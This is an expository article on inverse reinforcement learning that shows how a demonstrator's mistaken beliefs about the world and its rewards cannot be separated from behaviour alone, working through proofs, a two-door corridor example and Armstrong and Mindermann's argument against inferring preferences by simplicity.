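# Ambiguity between mistaken world models and rewards in inverse reinforcement learning

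## What inverse reinforcement learning infers, and where beliefs enter

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an engineer supplies a numerical reward and a program learns behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. In the inverse problem, the task is to infer the reward from the behaviour. The demonstrator is the person, animal or machine whose behaviour is observed, and the learner is the program or analyst that infers the reward.

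A person stands in a corridor where the left door leads to a library and the right door leads to a café. They go through the left door, and an observer who knows the floor plan will probably conclude that they wanted to read. In fact they wanted coffee and had mixed up the two rooms. The choice alone does not reveal the mistake, because someone who wanted a book and knew the building would do the same thing. The observer can conclude only that some goal, combined with some belief about the doors, makes the left one attractive. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help, because only the mistaken person needs directions.

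This problem already arises in large applications. A driver who keeps to a slow road may like the scenery, or may not know about the faster one. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they take to be the largest published application, in which researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. Recommendations based on the inferred preferences improved global route quality by 16 to 24%.

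### The Markov decision process

Nearly all work on the problem uses one model of behaviour, the Markov decision process. It describes someone who makes one choice after another in a world that responds partly by chance. At each step the demonstrator is in some state, takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state. The odds of each move depend only on the current state and the action, however the demonstrator got there. (The word "Markov" refers to that last condition.)

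In symbols, s is a state and a is an action, and there are finitely many of each. The reward function r(s, a) is a number for how much the demonstrator values taking action a in state s. The true dynamics P(s′ | s, a) are the actual probabilities of each next state s′. The policy π(a | s) is the probability with which the demonstrator takes action a in state s. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, sets the weight of reward one step later, so that with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now. The demonstrator tries to make this sum large, on average:

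r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The corridor example fits the model with three states (corridor, library, café) and two actions in the corridor. Only the library and the café have nonzero rewards.

A perfect maximiser would take the action with the highest expected total reward in every state, so apart from exact ties it would always choose the same action in a given state. People choose differently in what looks like the same situation, and a model that rules this out cannot explain the data. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) also points out that a perfect maximiser's choice does not vary smoothly with the reward, which is mathematically inconvenient. The choice can stay the same while the reward changes and then switch abruptly.

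### Softmax choice and the soft Bellman equation

The usual remedy is to let the demonstrator choose better actions more often without always choosing the best. Write Q(s, a) for the total the demonstrator expects if it takes action a now and carries on with its policy afterwards. The softmax policy is then

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σₐ′ exp(Q(s, a′)/λ)

where λ > 0 is the noise level. If one of two actions is worth 1 more than the other and λ = 1, the demonstrator takes the better one about 73% of the time. Halve λ and the figure rises to 88%. As λ falls towards zero the demonstrator becomes a perfect maximiser, and as λ grows its choices approach coin-flipping.

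Two more equations say where Q comes from:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P̂(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

v(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

Here v is the value function, the discounted future reward that the demonstrator expects from each state plus a bonus for randomness, and P̂ is the believed dynamics, the next-state probabilities the demonstrator plans with. Substituting the first line into the second gives the soft Bellman equation, which v must satisfy in all states at once. The log-sum-exp in the second line is a smooth approximation to the value of the best action. It is at least as large as the best Q and exceeds it by at most λ times the logarithm of the number of actions.

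Cao and colleagues derive these formulas by assuming that the demonstrator maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of the policy, where entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. In each state, the demonstrator picks the action probabilities that maximise average Q plus λ times entropy. The softmax formula gives these probabilities, and v(s) is the maximum. The soft Bellman equation has exactly one solution, because each pass through it shrinks the gap between any two candidate value functions to at most γ times its previous size. The forward problem, which is to find the policy given the reward, the believed dynamics, γ and λ, therefore has a single solution, and that policy is called softmax-optimal.

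This model is easy to confuse with a second softmax model, that of a "Boltzmann-rational" demonstrator. In the model above, the demonstrator takes its own future randomness into account when it plans, whereas a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator computes Q as if every later choice will be perfect. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) distinguish the two and prove that their policies leave a learner with the same uncertainty about the reward, so the distinction seldom matters for ambiguity.

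Economists study the same model as dynamic discrete choice, but they attribute the randomness to taste shocks rather than to deliberate randomization. The demonstrator always takes the action it likes best at that moment, but the observer cannot see these momentary preferences. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that when the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, the two accounts yield the same policy and the same records, so no amount of such records can distinguish them.

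### The expectation over next states

Dynamics enter these equations in one place, the sum over s′ in the formula for Q. The softmax rule takes Q as it comes, and so does the log-sum-exp. The reward r(s, a) is a matter of taste. (Some authors let the reward depend on the next state too. They then average it over next states, and the same expectation covers both the reward and the future value.)

That expectation is the demonstrator's, so the formula uses P̂ and not P. The person in the corridor acts on where they think the left door leads, and the real floor plan can influence the choice only through what they know of it. Many papers write a single symbol for both, which does no harm as long as the two agree. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, keep them separate. They model an AI system as maximising expected utility under its own internal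 model of the world, and see no reason in principle why that model should match reality. P̂ doesn't have to be a conscious forecast. Their example is a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. They use this description because it predicts what the bear does, and make no claim about what the bear thinks.

Taking the logarithm of the softmax rule for two actions a and b shows how belief and desire combine:

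log [π(a | s)/π(b | s)] = (1/λ) { r(s, a) − r(s, b) + γ Σₛ′ [P̂(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, b)] v(s′) }

A learner can measure the left side. On the right, the first difference is in immediate reward, and the sum is what the demonstrator expects to follow. In the corridor the first difference is zero, so the left side depends only on the sum, where beliefs multiply values. Reversing both which room the person expects behind each door and which room they prefer leaves the product unchanged. The learner observes only this product, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

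The true dynamics affect the record in another way, by determining which state actually comes next. Cao and colleagues note that with a long enough record, a learner can estimate π by counting how often the demonstrator took each action in each state, and P by counting how often each next state followed. The learner cannot estimate P̂ by counting, because the demonstrator's expectations show up in the record only through the actions.

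### The problem as Russell and Ng posed it

Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 1998. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) defined it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They suggested that a machine could use it to acquire a skill from an expert, by first learning what the expert was trying to achieve, and that a scientist could use it to find out what reward a natural system, such as a foraging animal, is optimising.

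Ng and Russell assumed a demonstrator that maximises reward perfectly, finitely many states and a reward that depends only on the state. Their central theorem, which Amin and Singh (2016) restate in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives an exact test for whether a reward fits an observed policy. A reward fits exactly when the demonstrator could not, in any state, expect a higher return by taking a different action once and then going back to its policy. Each combination of a state and an alternative action gives one linear inequality. The rewards that satisfy all the inequalities form a region, so the learner needs another criterion to choose among them. They chose the reward that made the observed policy outperform the alternatives by the widest margin.

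The reward a demonstrator can expect from a detour depends on transition probabilities, which the theorem takes from the environment. The learner is assumed to know these probabilities, and they also serve as the demonstrator's expectations. Cao and colleagues pose the softmax version in the same way: given the policy π and the transition probabilities P, find the reward r. Neither formulation separately represents the beliefs of a demonstrator who is wrong about the world. Economists call the assumption that people's expectations match the true probabilities "rational expectations", and they treat it as a substantive claim about people.

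### The familiar ambiguities

Even when the demonstrator's beliefs are accurate, its behaviour does not determine a unique reward, as Russell noted from the start. The clearest example is a constant reward, which gives a perfect maximiser no reason to prefer any action. Every policy is then optimal, including the one the learner observed. Under softmax choice, a constant reward makes all the Q values in a state equal, so the demonstrator picks uniformly at random. Any visible preference among actions therefore rules out a constant reward.

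Adding a constant c to every reward does not change the behavior that either model predicts. Every Q-value rises by c/(1 − γ), so the differences between actions stay the same. This holds whatever the demonstrator believes, because the probabilities in P̂ sum to one even when they are wrong.

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number does not change a perfect maximiser's choices. Amin and Singh compare this to quoting prices in cents instead of dollars. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states, for example, express the same incentives as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. But doubling the rewards makes a softmax demonstrator with a fixed noise level λ favour higher-value actions more strongly, and only doubling λ as well restores the old policy. A learner can therefore determine the scale of the demonstrator's rewards only when it knows the noise level.

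Shaping is another familiar ambiguity, but unlike a change of units, it depends on the demonstrator's beliefs about transitions. For any function Φ of the state, the shaping term adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. The Φ added on arriving in a state is subtracted, after discounting, on leaving it, so only −Φ of the starting state remains. This is the same for every plan from that state, so the policy does not change. To write the term as part of r(s, a), however, the learner must average Φ(s′) over next states, and the terms cancel only if that average uses the probabilities the demonstrator plans with. Rawat and Rust warn that a reward containing an average computed under one set of dynamics can predict different behaviour from the original reward when the dynamics change.

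Skalse and colleagues prove that if the demonstrator is softmax and the dynamics and noise level are known, the reward is determined up to shaping terms and shifts of reward among possible next states that keep each action's average reward the same. (Adding a constant is shaping with a constant Φ.) This strong result depends on knowing which dynamics the demonstrator plans with. Without that knowledge, the same behaviour can fit rewards that represent different goals. Someone who wants coffee and someone who wants a book may walk to the same door because they hold different beliefs about what is behind it, but they would act differently after reading a sign that said what was inside.

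Counting unknowns gives a rough idea of how much ambiguity false beliefs add. Rawat and Rust do a similar count in general terms. In a small case with ten states and four actions in each, a policy contains 30 free numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to one. The reward function has 40, and the believed dynamics have another 360.

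## Proof that any observed policy fits any believed dynamics

A surplus of unknowns suggests ambiguity without proving it, because the equations could still tie beliefs to rewards in a way that a simple count misses. The proof starts from a theorem about one fixed set of dynamics. Cao and colleagues take any policy that gives every action some probability and choose a number v(s) for each state, in any way at all. They then write down a reward that makes the policy softmax-optimal:

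r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The arbitrary v is the demonstrator's value function under this reward, and no other reward gives both π and v.

### Why the formula works

Half of the argument shows that only the reward given by the formula can produce both π and v. The denominator of the softmax rule equals exp(v(s)/λ), so λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − v(s). Replacing Q with the immediate reward plus the discounted future value and solving for r gives the formula.

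The other half needs more care. We chose v arbitrarily, so we must check that it is the value function this reward generates.

1. Compute Q from the constructed reward, using v for the future. The two sums over next states cancel and leave Q(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s).
2. Put this Q into the log-sum-exp. Each term becomes π(a | s) times exp(v(s)/λ). The probabilities add up to one, so the result is v(s) again, and v satisfies the soft Bellman equation.
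3. That equation has only one solution, so v is the value function.
4. The softmax policy is exp((Q − v)/λ), which by step 1 equals π.

Cao and colleagues prove step 3 differently, without assuming that the solution is unique. They consider the gap between the true value function and v. In the state where the gap is smallest, it is at least γ times an average of the gaps in the possible next states, and so at least γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, the smallest gap cannot be negative. A matching argument shows that the largest gap cannot be positive, so the gap is zero everywhere.

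When the dynamics are fixed, the freedom to choose v is equivalent to the shaping ambiguity. Two choices of v give rewards that differ by a shaping term whose function Φ is the difference between the two v's. Kang credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002 that the reward has no other ambiguity in this case.

Cao and colleagues also tried it on a computer. They generated a random problem with ten states and five actions and gave a fitting program the exact policy and the exact transition probabilities. From six random starting points the program matched the policy almost perfectly, and it still got the rewards wrong. More demonstrations could not have helped, since the program had no sampling error to begin with. (Behaviour under a second, sufficiently different set of known dynamics can settle the reward up to a constant, as they prove in a later theorem.)

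The theorem assumes that every action has positive probability because its formula uses the logarithm of that probability, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The result also holds for a perfect maximiser, who takes a single action in each state, but the proof uses a simpler reward function. In every state, the observed action gets a reward of 1 and all other actions get 0. The observed policy is then optimal under any dynamics, because it earns 1 at every step and no plan can earn more.

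The other condition is the infinite time horizon. With a fixed final date, Cao and colleagues use the same formula with a separate v for each date, and the ambiguity remains. The ambiguity shrinks if the learner assumes the reward is the same at every date. A demonstrator with little time left behaves differently from one with plenty, and under suitable conditions on the known dynamics, those differences determine the reward up to a constant.

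### Replacing the true dynamics with a belief

The proof asks very little of P. Steps 1 and 2 go through for any numbers, because the sums cancel. Step 3 needs each P(· | s, a) to be a list of probabilities, non-negative and adding up to one. At no point does it matter whether the world really moves according to P. A false belief is also a list of probabilities, so P̂ can take its place:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ P̂(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

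For every policy with positive probabilities, every believed dynamics P̂, however inaccurate, and every v, exactly one reward makes a demonstrator with those beliefs behave as observed. Even perfect knowledge of the true dynamics P therefore doesn't help the learner here, unless they also assume something about how P̂ relates to P.

The formula also shows how much the reward must change to offset a change in belief. If v stays fixed and the belief changes from P̂₁ to P̂₂, the fitted reward for each action changes by γ times the drop in the demonstrator's expected value of the next state. An action therefore needs less reward of its own when the demonstrator believes it leads to more valuable states.

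Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) encountered this trade-off in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* while designing an algorithm that estimates the reward and P̂ together. The algorithm can make an observed action more probable either by raising the reward that follows it or by tilting P̂ towards valuable next states, and the demonstrations favour neither change over the other. They write that one cannot separate "truly high reward and falsely optimistic dynamics" without a further constraint, so they add a prior that favours internal models which predict the recorded transitions well. They say it helps only "to some extent", which seems right, because the prior penalises false beliefs but cannot distinguish between two rewards that both fit an accurate belief.

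### The reward that fits every belief at once

Suppose v is the same in all states. The average of v over next states is then that same number, whichever probabilities go into it, and P̂ disappears from the formula. Setting v to zero leaves

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s)

or simply log π when λ = 1. Each action is worth the logarithm of how often the demonstrator takes it. An action with probability 0.8 gets a reward of −0.223, and one with probability 0.2 gets −1.609. This single reward reproduces the policy under every believed dynamics.

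Rawat and Rust call it the "trivial estimator" and use it to warn about perfect fit. It restates the frequencies in other units. A demonstrator with this reward would behave the same way wherever its actions led, because no state is better than any other. Very few people who study human goals would accept that prediction.

Still, the assumption behind it is common. In maximum-entropy methods, a large family of inverse reinforcement learning algorithms, the probability of a trajectory grows with the exponential of its total reward. Cao and colleagues compare this with the softmax model and conclude that many such methods implicitly assume a constant value function. They call the resulting demonstrator "myopic" because it considers only the immediate reward of each action and has no reason to prefer one next state over another.

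### Counting the unknowns in a small case

A problem with three states and two actions in each has three observed numbers and 18 unknowns, counted the same way as for ten states and four actions. Six of the unknowns are rewards and 12 are belief probabilities.

The theorem confirms this count by accounting for all 15 remaining dimensions. Twelve come from the choice of P̂ and three from the choice of v, and these choices then determine the reward. If the learner knew P̂, only the three dimensions for v would remain, and one of those is a harmless constant that shifts every reward equally.

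Rawat and Rust's general formula gives 22 unknowns for a problem of this size. It includes the discount factor, counts all 18 transition probabilities without using the fact that they sum to one for each state and action, and fixes one reward per state in advance. This count also leads to the same conclusion. Both counts assume the softmax rule, and a learner who must also infer how the demonstrator plans has even more candidates to consider.

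### Two doors, three explanations

The corridor with two doors is a problem of this size. The left door leads to the library (A) and the right door to the café (B). For simplicity, the person stays in whichever room they enter, choosing between two idle actions with probability 0.5 each. In the corridor, they take the left door with probability 0.8. This probability is best read as the share among many first-time visitors with the same floor plan in mind, because one person who used the doors every day would notice a mistake. The discount factor is 0.9 and λ = 1.

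The logarithm of 0.8/0.2 is 1.386, and any explanation has to produce this number. It can come from a liking for one door as such, or from what the person expects behind the doors, discounted by 0.9. If the doors themselves are equally pleasant, the room expected on the left must be worth 1.386/0.9 = 1.54 more than the other. Three explanations fit exactly:

| Explanation | Left door believed to lead to | v(A) − v(B) | Extra reward for the left door |
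|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the library and knows the building | A | 1.54 | 0 |
| Wants the café and has the rooms swapped | B | −1.54 | 0 |
| Likes the left door, indifferent between rooms | either room | 0 | 1.386 |

A room that is better by 0.154 per step is enough to produce a value gap of 1.54. Someone who stays in a room for good collects its reward at every step, and with γ = 0.9 a constant reward adds up to ten times its size.

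The first row also illustrates the general formula, with v(A) = 1.54, v(B) = 0, and a corridor value of log 5, or 1.609. The formula gives −0.223 + 1.609 − 1.386 = 0 for the left door and −1.609 + 1.609 − 0 = 0 for the right door, so neither door has any reward of its own, as the row assumes.

If we keep those values but swap the beliefs, the formula gives a reward of 1.386 for the left door and −1.386 for the right. In this fourth explanation, the person prefers the library and wrongly thinks it is on the right, but usually takes the left door anyway because they like that door more by 2.77. This is far-fetched, but the theorem guarantees a reward for every combination of values and beliefs.

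Degrees of confidence add more. Write p_L for the probability that the person gives to finding A behind the left door, and p_R for the same probability on the right. If they are sure that each door leads to one of the two rooms, every explanation satisfies

1.386 = [extra reward for the left door] + 0.9 (p_L − p_R) [v(A) − v(B)]

For instance, someone with no preference between doors who thinks A is 90% likely to be behind the left door and 30% likely to be behind the right needs a value gap of 2.57 instead of 1.54. The one observed number constrains four unknowns. After reading a sign with the true layout, the first person and the person who prefers the left door would still go left 80% of the time, while the person with swapped beliefs would go left only 20% of the time.

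### What beliefs alone can explain

In that equation, the reward for a door can be any number, so it can make up the remaining difference for any behaviour and any beliefs. Changing the beliefs can make up only a limited difference, because probabilities must lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose the person cares only about which room they end up in, so the extra reward for the door is zero, and hold the values of the two rooms fixed. Since p_L − p_R lies between −1 and 1, some beliefs fit the policy if and only if the rooms differ in value by at least 1.54. For example, a person who values the café by 3 more than the library will go left 80% of the time if they put about 76% on the café being on the left and 24% on its being on the right. If the gap is only 1, no beliefs fit, because even someone certain that the better room was on the left would go there only 71% of the time.

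In any problem where rewards don't depend on the action, the log-odds between two actions are likewise at most γ/λ times the difference in value between the most and least valuable states. Strong regularities in behaviour therefore show that something matters to the demonstrator and put a lower limit on how much, but in the corridor they don't show which room matters.

Economists have worked out this case in detail for decision-makers who maximise perfectly. In *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, de Oliveira and Lamba (2025) suppose that an analyst knows a person's payoffs but not the person's initial beliefs or what they later learned. They ask which sequences of choices some combination of beliefs and new information could justify. In a one-step problem, the classic Wald–Pearce lemma shows that a choice cannot be justified by any belief if and only if some other choice, or a random mixture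 of choices, does strictly better in every possible state of the world.

In one of their examples, a firm can adopt technology X or Y now, or wait. The technology that suits the state of the world pays 5 and the other pays 3. Waiting multiplies the payoff by a factor δ below 1. If the firm tosses a coin between X and Y today, its expected payoff is 4 in either state, while waiting pays at most 5δ. If δ is below 0.8, no belief about the state or about what the firm will learn can justify waiting. If δ is 0.8 or above, waiting makes sense if the firm thinks both states are equally likely and expects to learn which one holds before it has to choose.

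Beliefs can justify a sequence of actions even when another sequence would have done better in every state. In one example, a chief executive pays for the first round of a project and then pulls out. This loses 1 unit in every state, while never investing would have lost nothing, but it makes sense if good news came before the first round and bad news after it. De Oliveira and Lamba prove that a sequence is unjustifiable only if some plan of deviation, which may not rely on information from later periods, improves on it in every state without doing harm elsewhere in the decision tree. By this test, a single case of investing and then pulling out is justifiable. Across many firms, however, at most two-thirds could rationally do this.

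These limits let an analyst learn about preferences without assuming anything about information. If a single firm waits, its δ must be at least 0.8, and if 90% of similar firms wait, δ must be at least 0.95. A softmax demonstrator sometimes takes even a hopeless action, so the limit applies to how often it takes the action rather than whether it ever does, as with the 71% in the corridor.

de Oliveira and Lamba also demand more discipline of beliefs than the inverse reinforcement learning problem does. Their decision-maker starts from one prior and updates it by Bayes' rule, whereas P̂ may be any set of probabilities. But in both settings a known goal leaves some behaviour unexplained, and a free reward function leaves none.

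### Restricting the reward

If an unrestricted reward can explain any policy, one response is to restrict it. Economists often do this by fixing the reward of one action in each state in advance, usually at zero. Kang shows that if the dynamics are also known, the policy determines all the other rewards. He describes fixing these rewards as "a normalization, not a restriction", while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous".

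Both can be right in the two-door example. Suppose we fix the reward of the right door at zero, and do the same for one idle action in each room. The two idle actions in a room are equally frequent and have the same consequences, so the second must also have zero reward. The rooms then have equal value, and the calculation gives the left door a reward of 1.386, whatever the person believes. Fixing these rewards ruled out no behaviour, which is Kang's point. But it also led the calculation to attribute the person's choice to a preference for the left door, when the person was looking for coffee, and the perfect fit doesn't reveal this error.

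Machine-learning researchers more often require the reward to depend on the state alone. This does exclude some beliefs. The log-odds formula then loses its reward difference, and only the expected future remains:

λ log [π(a | s)/π(b | s)] = γ Σₛ′ [P̂(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, b)] v(s′)

Cao and colleagues prove that, for given dynamics, a state-only reward exists exactly when a single v satisfies this equation for all states and actions. If the agent believes its actions make no difference, the right side is zero, so every action must be equally likely and an 80/20 split between the doors is impossible. Requiring a state-only reward therefore rules out an agent that likes one door regardless of where it leads, and any agent that believes both doors lead to the same room.

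Less extreme beliefs can fail too. With three states and two actions, there are three equations but only two effective unknowns, because only differences in v matter. So for most believed dynamics, no state-only reward fits a given policy. Across all beliefs, requiring a state-only reward reduces the free dimensions from 15 to 12.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's moves from an imitator's, and aims to extract a reward that remains valid in new environments. Kang shows that when training succeeds completely and outcomes are deterministic, the method recovers log π, which is the trivial reward again. When the dynamics are known, it can recover the demonstrator's own reward, but this requires rewards that depend only on states, deterministic outcomes, sufficiently connected states and training that reaches its ideal end point. If any of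 these conditions fails, the shaping ambiguity returns.

Even where all four hold, the argument takes the demonstrator's dynamics as given. Suppose a second corridor has doors to the same two rooms, but the person goes left there only 20% of the time. With a state-only reward, they cannot believe that the left door leads to A in both corridors, because they would then behave the same way in both. They must think the layouts differ, so the learner has learned something about their beliefs. But the person may want the library and expect it on the left in the first corridor and on the right in the second, or they may want the café and expect it in those places. This reversal is always possible when every state has two actions. If the believed effects of the two actions are swapped everywhere and the sign of v is changed, a state-only reward still reproduces the policy exactly, but the demonstrator's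 ranking of the states is reversed.

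## Proofs for demonstrators of unknown rationality

So far the learner has known how the demonstrator turns rewards and beliefs into choices. But real people also misjudge odds, forget things, follow habits and plan only a few steps ahead. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped the assumption of good planning altogether and asked what behaviour can still reveal.

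A planner here is any function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. A person is modeled as a planner p paired with a reward r, and the pair fits the observed policy π when p(r) = π. The planner covers everything about the person except what they want, including their skill, biases and beliefs about the world. A policy assigns one action to each state, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. The learner already has the true environment and the person's action in every state, so further observation would add no information.

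### Any reward fits any policy

By Theorem 1, for every policy π and every reward r, some planner p satisfies p(r) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward. The theorem also includes the converse that for any planner and any policy it can produce, some reward makes it produce that policy, which is true by definition. Both proofs are trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann say, because the scheme sets no condition on how a planner must treat different rewards.

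A small example shows how little behaviour reveals about the reward. Suppose a person chooses once between left and right, and there are nine candidate rewards. A planner assigns left or right to each reward, so there are 2⁹ = 512 planners. If the person goes left, exactly 256 planners fit that choice for each reward. A learner that starts by treating all planners as equally likely therefore doesn't change its beliefs about the reward. To learn anything about it, the learner has to treat some planners as more likely than others before observing the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of Hume's point that no description of what is can by itself establish what ought to be.

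### What a helper stands to lose

A machine that cannot find out a person's actual reward might still try to act cautiously. Its regret is how far its policy falls short of the best policy for that reward. Armstrong and Mindermann take their bound on regret from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies a machine that sees only a corrupted version of its true reward.

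The proof pairs each reward r with its negative, −r. If the helper's policy has return G under r, it has return −G under −r. Let M and m be the highest and lowest returns that any policy can get under r. The highest possible return under −r is then −m. The helper's regret is M − G if the reward is r and G − m if it is −r. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more. Now choose the r for which M − m is largest. This gap is the largest regret any policy can have, and every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half of it.

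In the simplest case, tossing a coin gives exactly half the maximum regret. If coffee is worth 1 and a book −1, or the other way round, a helper that always brings coffee risks a regret of 2, while one that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 either way. In their introduction, Armstrong and Mindermann describe the potential regret as "near-maximal", which is a stronger claim than the theorem's factor of one half.

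*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a similar bound for choosing a single action. If two possible worlds generate the same records but call for different actions, any procedure's probabilities of choosing correctly in the two worlds add up to at most one. The procedure is therefore wrong at least half the time in at least one of them, no matter how long the records are. Reliable statements of preference, interventions, or justified limits on which worlds are possible can distinguish the two worlds.

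### The argument against simplicity

Learners usually escape results of this kind by preferring simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that the escape fails here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object, and they describe three degenerate pairs that fit any policy π:

- **Indifferent:** the reward is zero everywhere, and the planner returns π regardless. The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
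- **Greedy:** the reward r_π is 1 for the action π prescribes and 0 for any other. The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- **Anti-greedy:** the reward is −r_π, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The person dislikes everything they do and always does it.

None of these three pairs takes much more code than π itself. The shortest program for any planner and reward that fit π can produce π by running the planner on the reward, and a few more lines turn π into any of the three pairs. Each of the three is therefore longer than the simplest fitting pair by at most a constant c, the length of those extra lines.

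A related construction starts from a pair (p, r), a planner and a reward, that people would accept as a fair account of the person. It defines a second planner −p by −p(r) = p(−r). If (p, r) fits the behaviour, then so does (−p, −r), because the two minus signs cancel. The flipped pair describes someone who has the opposite goals and acts against them, and its description is longer only by the code for two minus signs.

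A learner that assumes p when the person uses −p will infer the exact opposite of what the person wants. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) gives a general test for when assuming the wrong planner is harmless. Provided the assumed planner gives acceptable answers when it is right, the actual planner must behave as the assumed one would if given a harmlessly altered reward, such as one that ranks all policies in the same order. Negating the reward reverses that order, so assuming p in place of −p fails the test.

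Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the reasonable pair is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it must encode every human bias and its size. For example, in one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The reasonable pair also contains enough information to compute how far the person falls short of their own goals in every state, whereas this shortfall is always zero for the indifferent and greedy pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people disagree about what is rational, across cultures and even with their own earlier judgements, and that nobody has found a simple method for separating wants from errors.

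### Weak points and replies

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could design a language in which the program for the reasonable pair is the single character 0 and every rival pair needs an enormous program. Changing the language changes program lengths by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. They therefore limit the claim to "reasonable" languages, in which steps such as adding a minus sign are short, and rely on intuition to judge how short is short enough. They call the resulting propositions "semi-formal". The claim that the reasonable pair is far from the simplest is only a conjecture, and they describe their arguments for it as mostly qualitative.

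"Comparable complexity" is also a weaker finding than it sounds. In the usual prior over programs, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight. If the two minus signs add 20 bits, the flipped pair starts with about a millionth of the original's weight. The proposition allows for such a gap and doesn't establish which pair is shorter. Still, the number of bits needed to encode a minus sign would be an odd basis for deciding what a person wants.

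The conjecture has a more serious gap. The arguments show that the reasonable pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex too, so the pair must be compared with the shortest program for that behaviour. If brains work by feeding something like a reward into something like a planner, the shortest program might use that same pair to produce the behaviour, and the degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer. The best reply is probably the map of mistakes, which looks like information that the policy alone does not contain. But the reply would fail if some short calculation could extract the map from the policy, and nobody has shown that no such calculation exists.

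One might also object that the argument would undermine Occam's razor in physics, where any history of events can be split into laws and initial conditions in silly ways. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No evidence can change the probability of this theory relative to general relativity, but a physicist who only wants predictions can use either. The choice between rewards does matter, because a machine that maximises the wrong one will act very differently. A commenter on the piece gives the example of someone who drinks coffee and avoids heroin. One account treats drinking the coffee as the mistake and another treats avoiding the heroin as the mistake, yet both predict the same behaviour.

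Other measures of simplicity do little better. Armstrong and Mindermann consider penalising running time as well as program length. This seems to count against the greedy pair, whose planner must run π once for each available action, but a planner that can read the reward's source code avoids the extra runs by recognising π inside it. Requiring the planner and the reward to have similar lengths excludes all three pairs, but probably allows mixtures that are indifferent in some states and greedy in others.

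In the published NeurIPS reviews of the submitted paper (2018), one referee also objected that it made strong claims without any human data. Another pointed out that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the regret theorem, and that the submission assumed, without showing, that the reasonable pair was complex even for someone who knew the policy. The authors' reply persuaded this referee on the second point but not the first. The referee seems right about the theorem, because the bound requires only that a reward and its opposite fit the same data, whether the cause is a corrupted signal or an unknown planner.

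Researchers have since mostly taken the result as given and looked for extra data. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) conclude that a method must either assume a planner or learn about the planner from examples. They train a network on behaviour paired with known rewards, and it can then infer rewards from new behaviour of the same kind.

### False beliefs as a restricted class of planners

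The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed predicting things by treating them as rational and working out what they ought to believe. In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong observes that leaving the beliefs open lets us model a lot of irrationality. The false-belief model of the earlier sections also models irrationality by leaving beliefs open. With γ and λ fixed, each believed dynamics P̂ defines one planner, which maps a reward to the softmax-optimal policy under P̂. These planners are a very small fraction of all possible planners, and restricting the learner to them removes some of the degenerate pairs.

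The indifferent pair goes first, because under softmax choice a constant reward, zero included, cannot produce a visible preference among actions.

The data also rule out the anti-greedy pair. In every state, −r_π gives −1 for the person's usual action and 0 for any other. All states are then equally valuable whatever the person believes about the transitions, so expected future rewards can't make up for the −1. The person would take their usual action less often than any other, which contradicts the data.

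A softened form of the greedy pair remains, with the trivial reward λ log π, which fits the behaviour under every belief. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state rules out this pair unless the policy is uniform.

The flipped pair is harder to rule out. No false-belief planner is the negative of another. If the reward is 1 for the same action in every state and 0 for all others, every false-belief planner takes that action more often than the others, and the negative of such a planner takes it less often. This rules out perverse planning, but the reversed preference can still fit the behavior if the person has suitable false beliefs.

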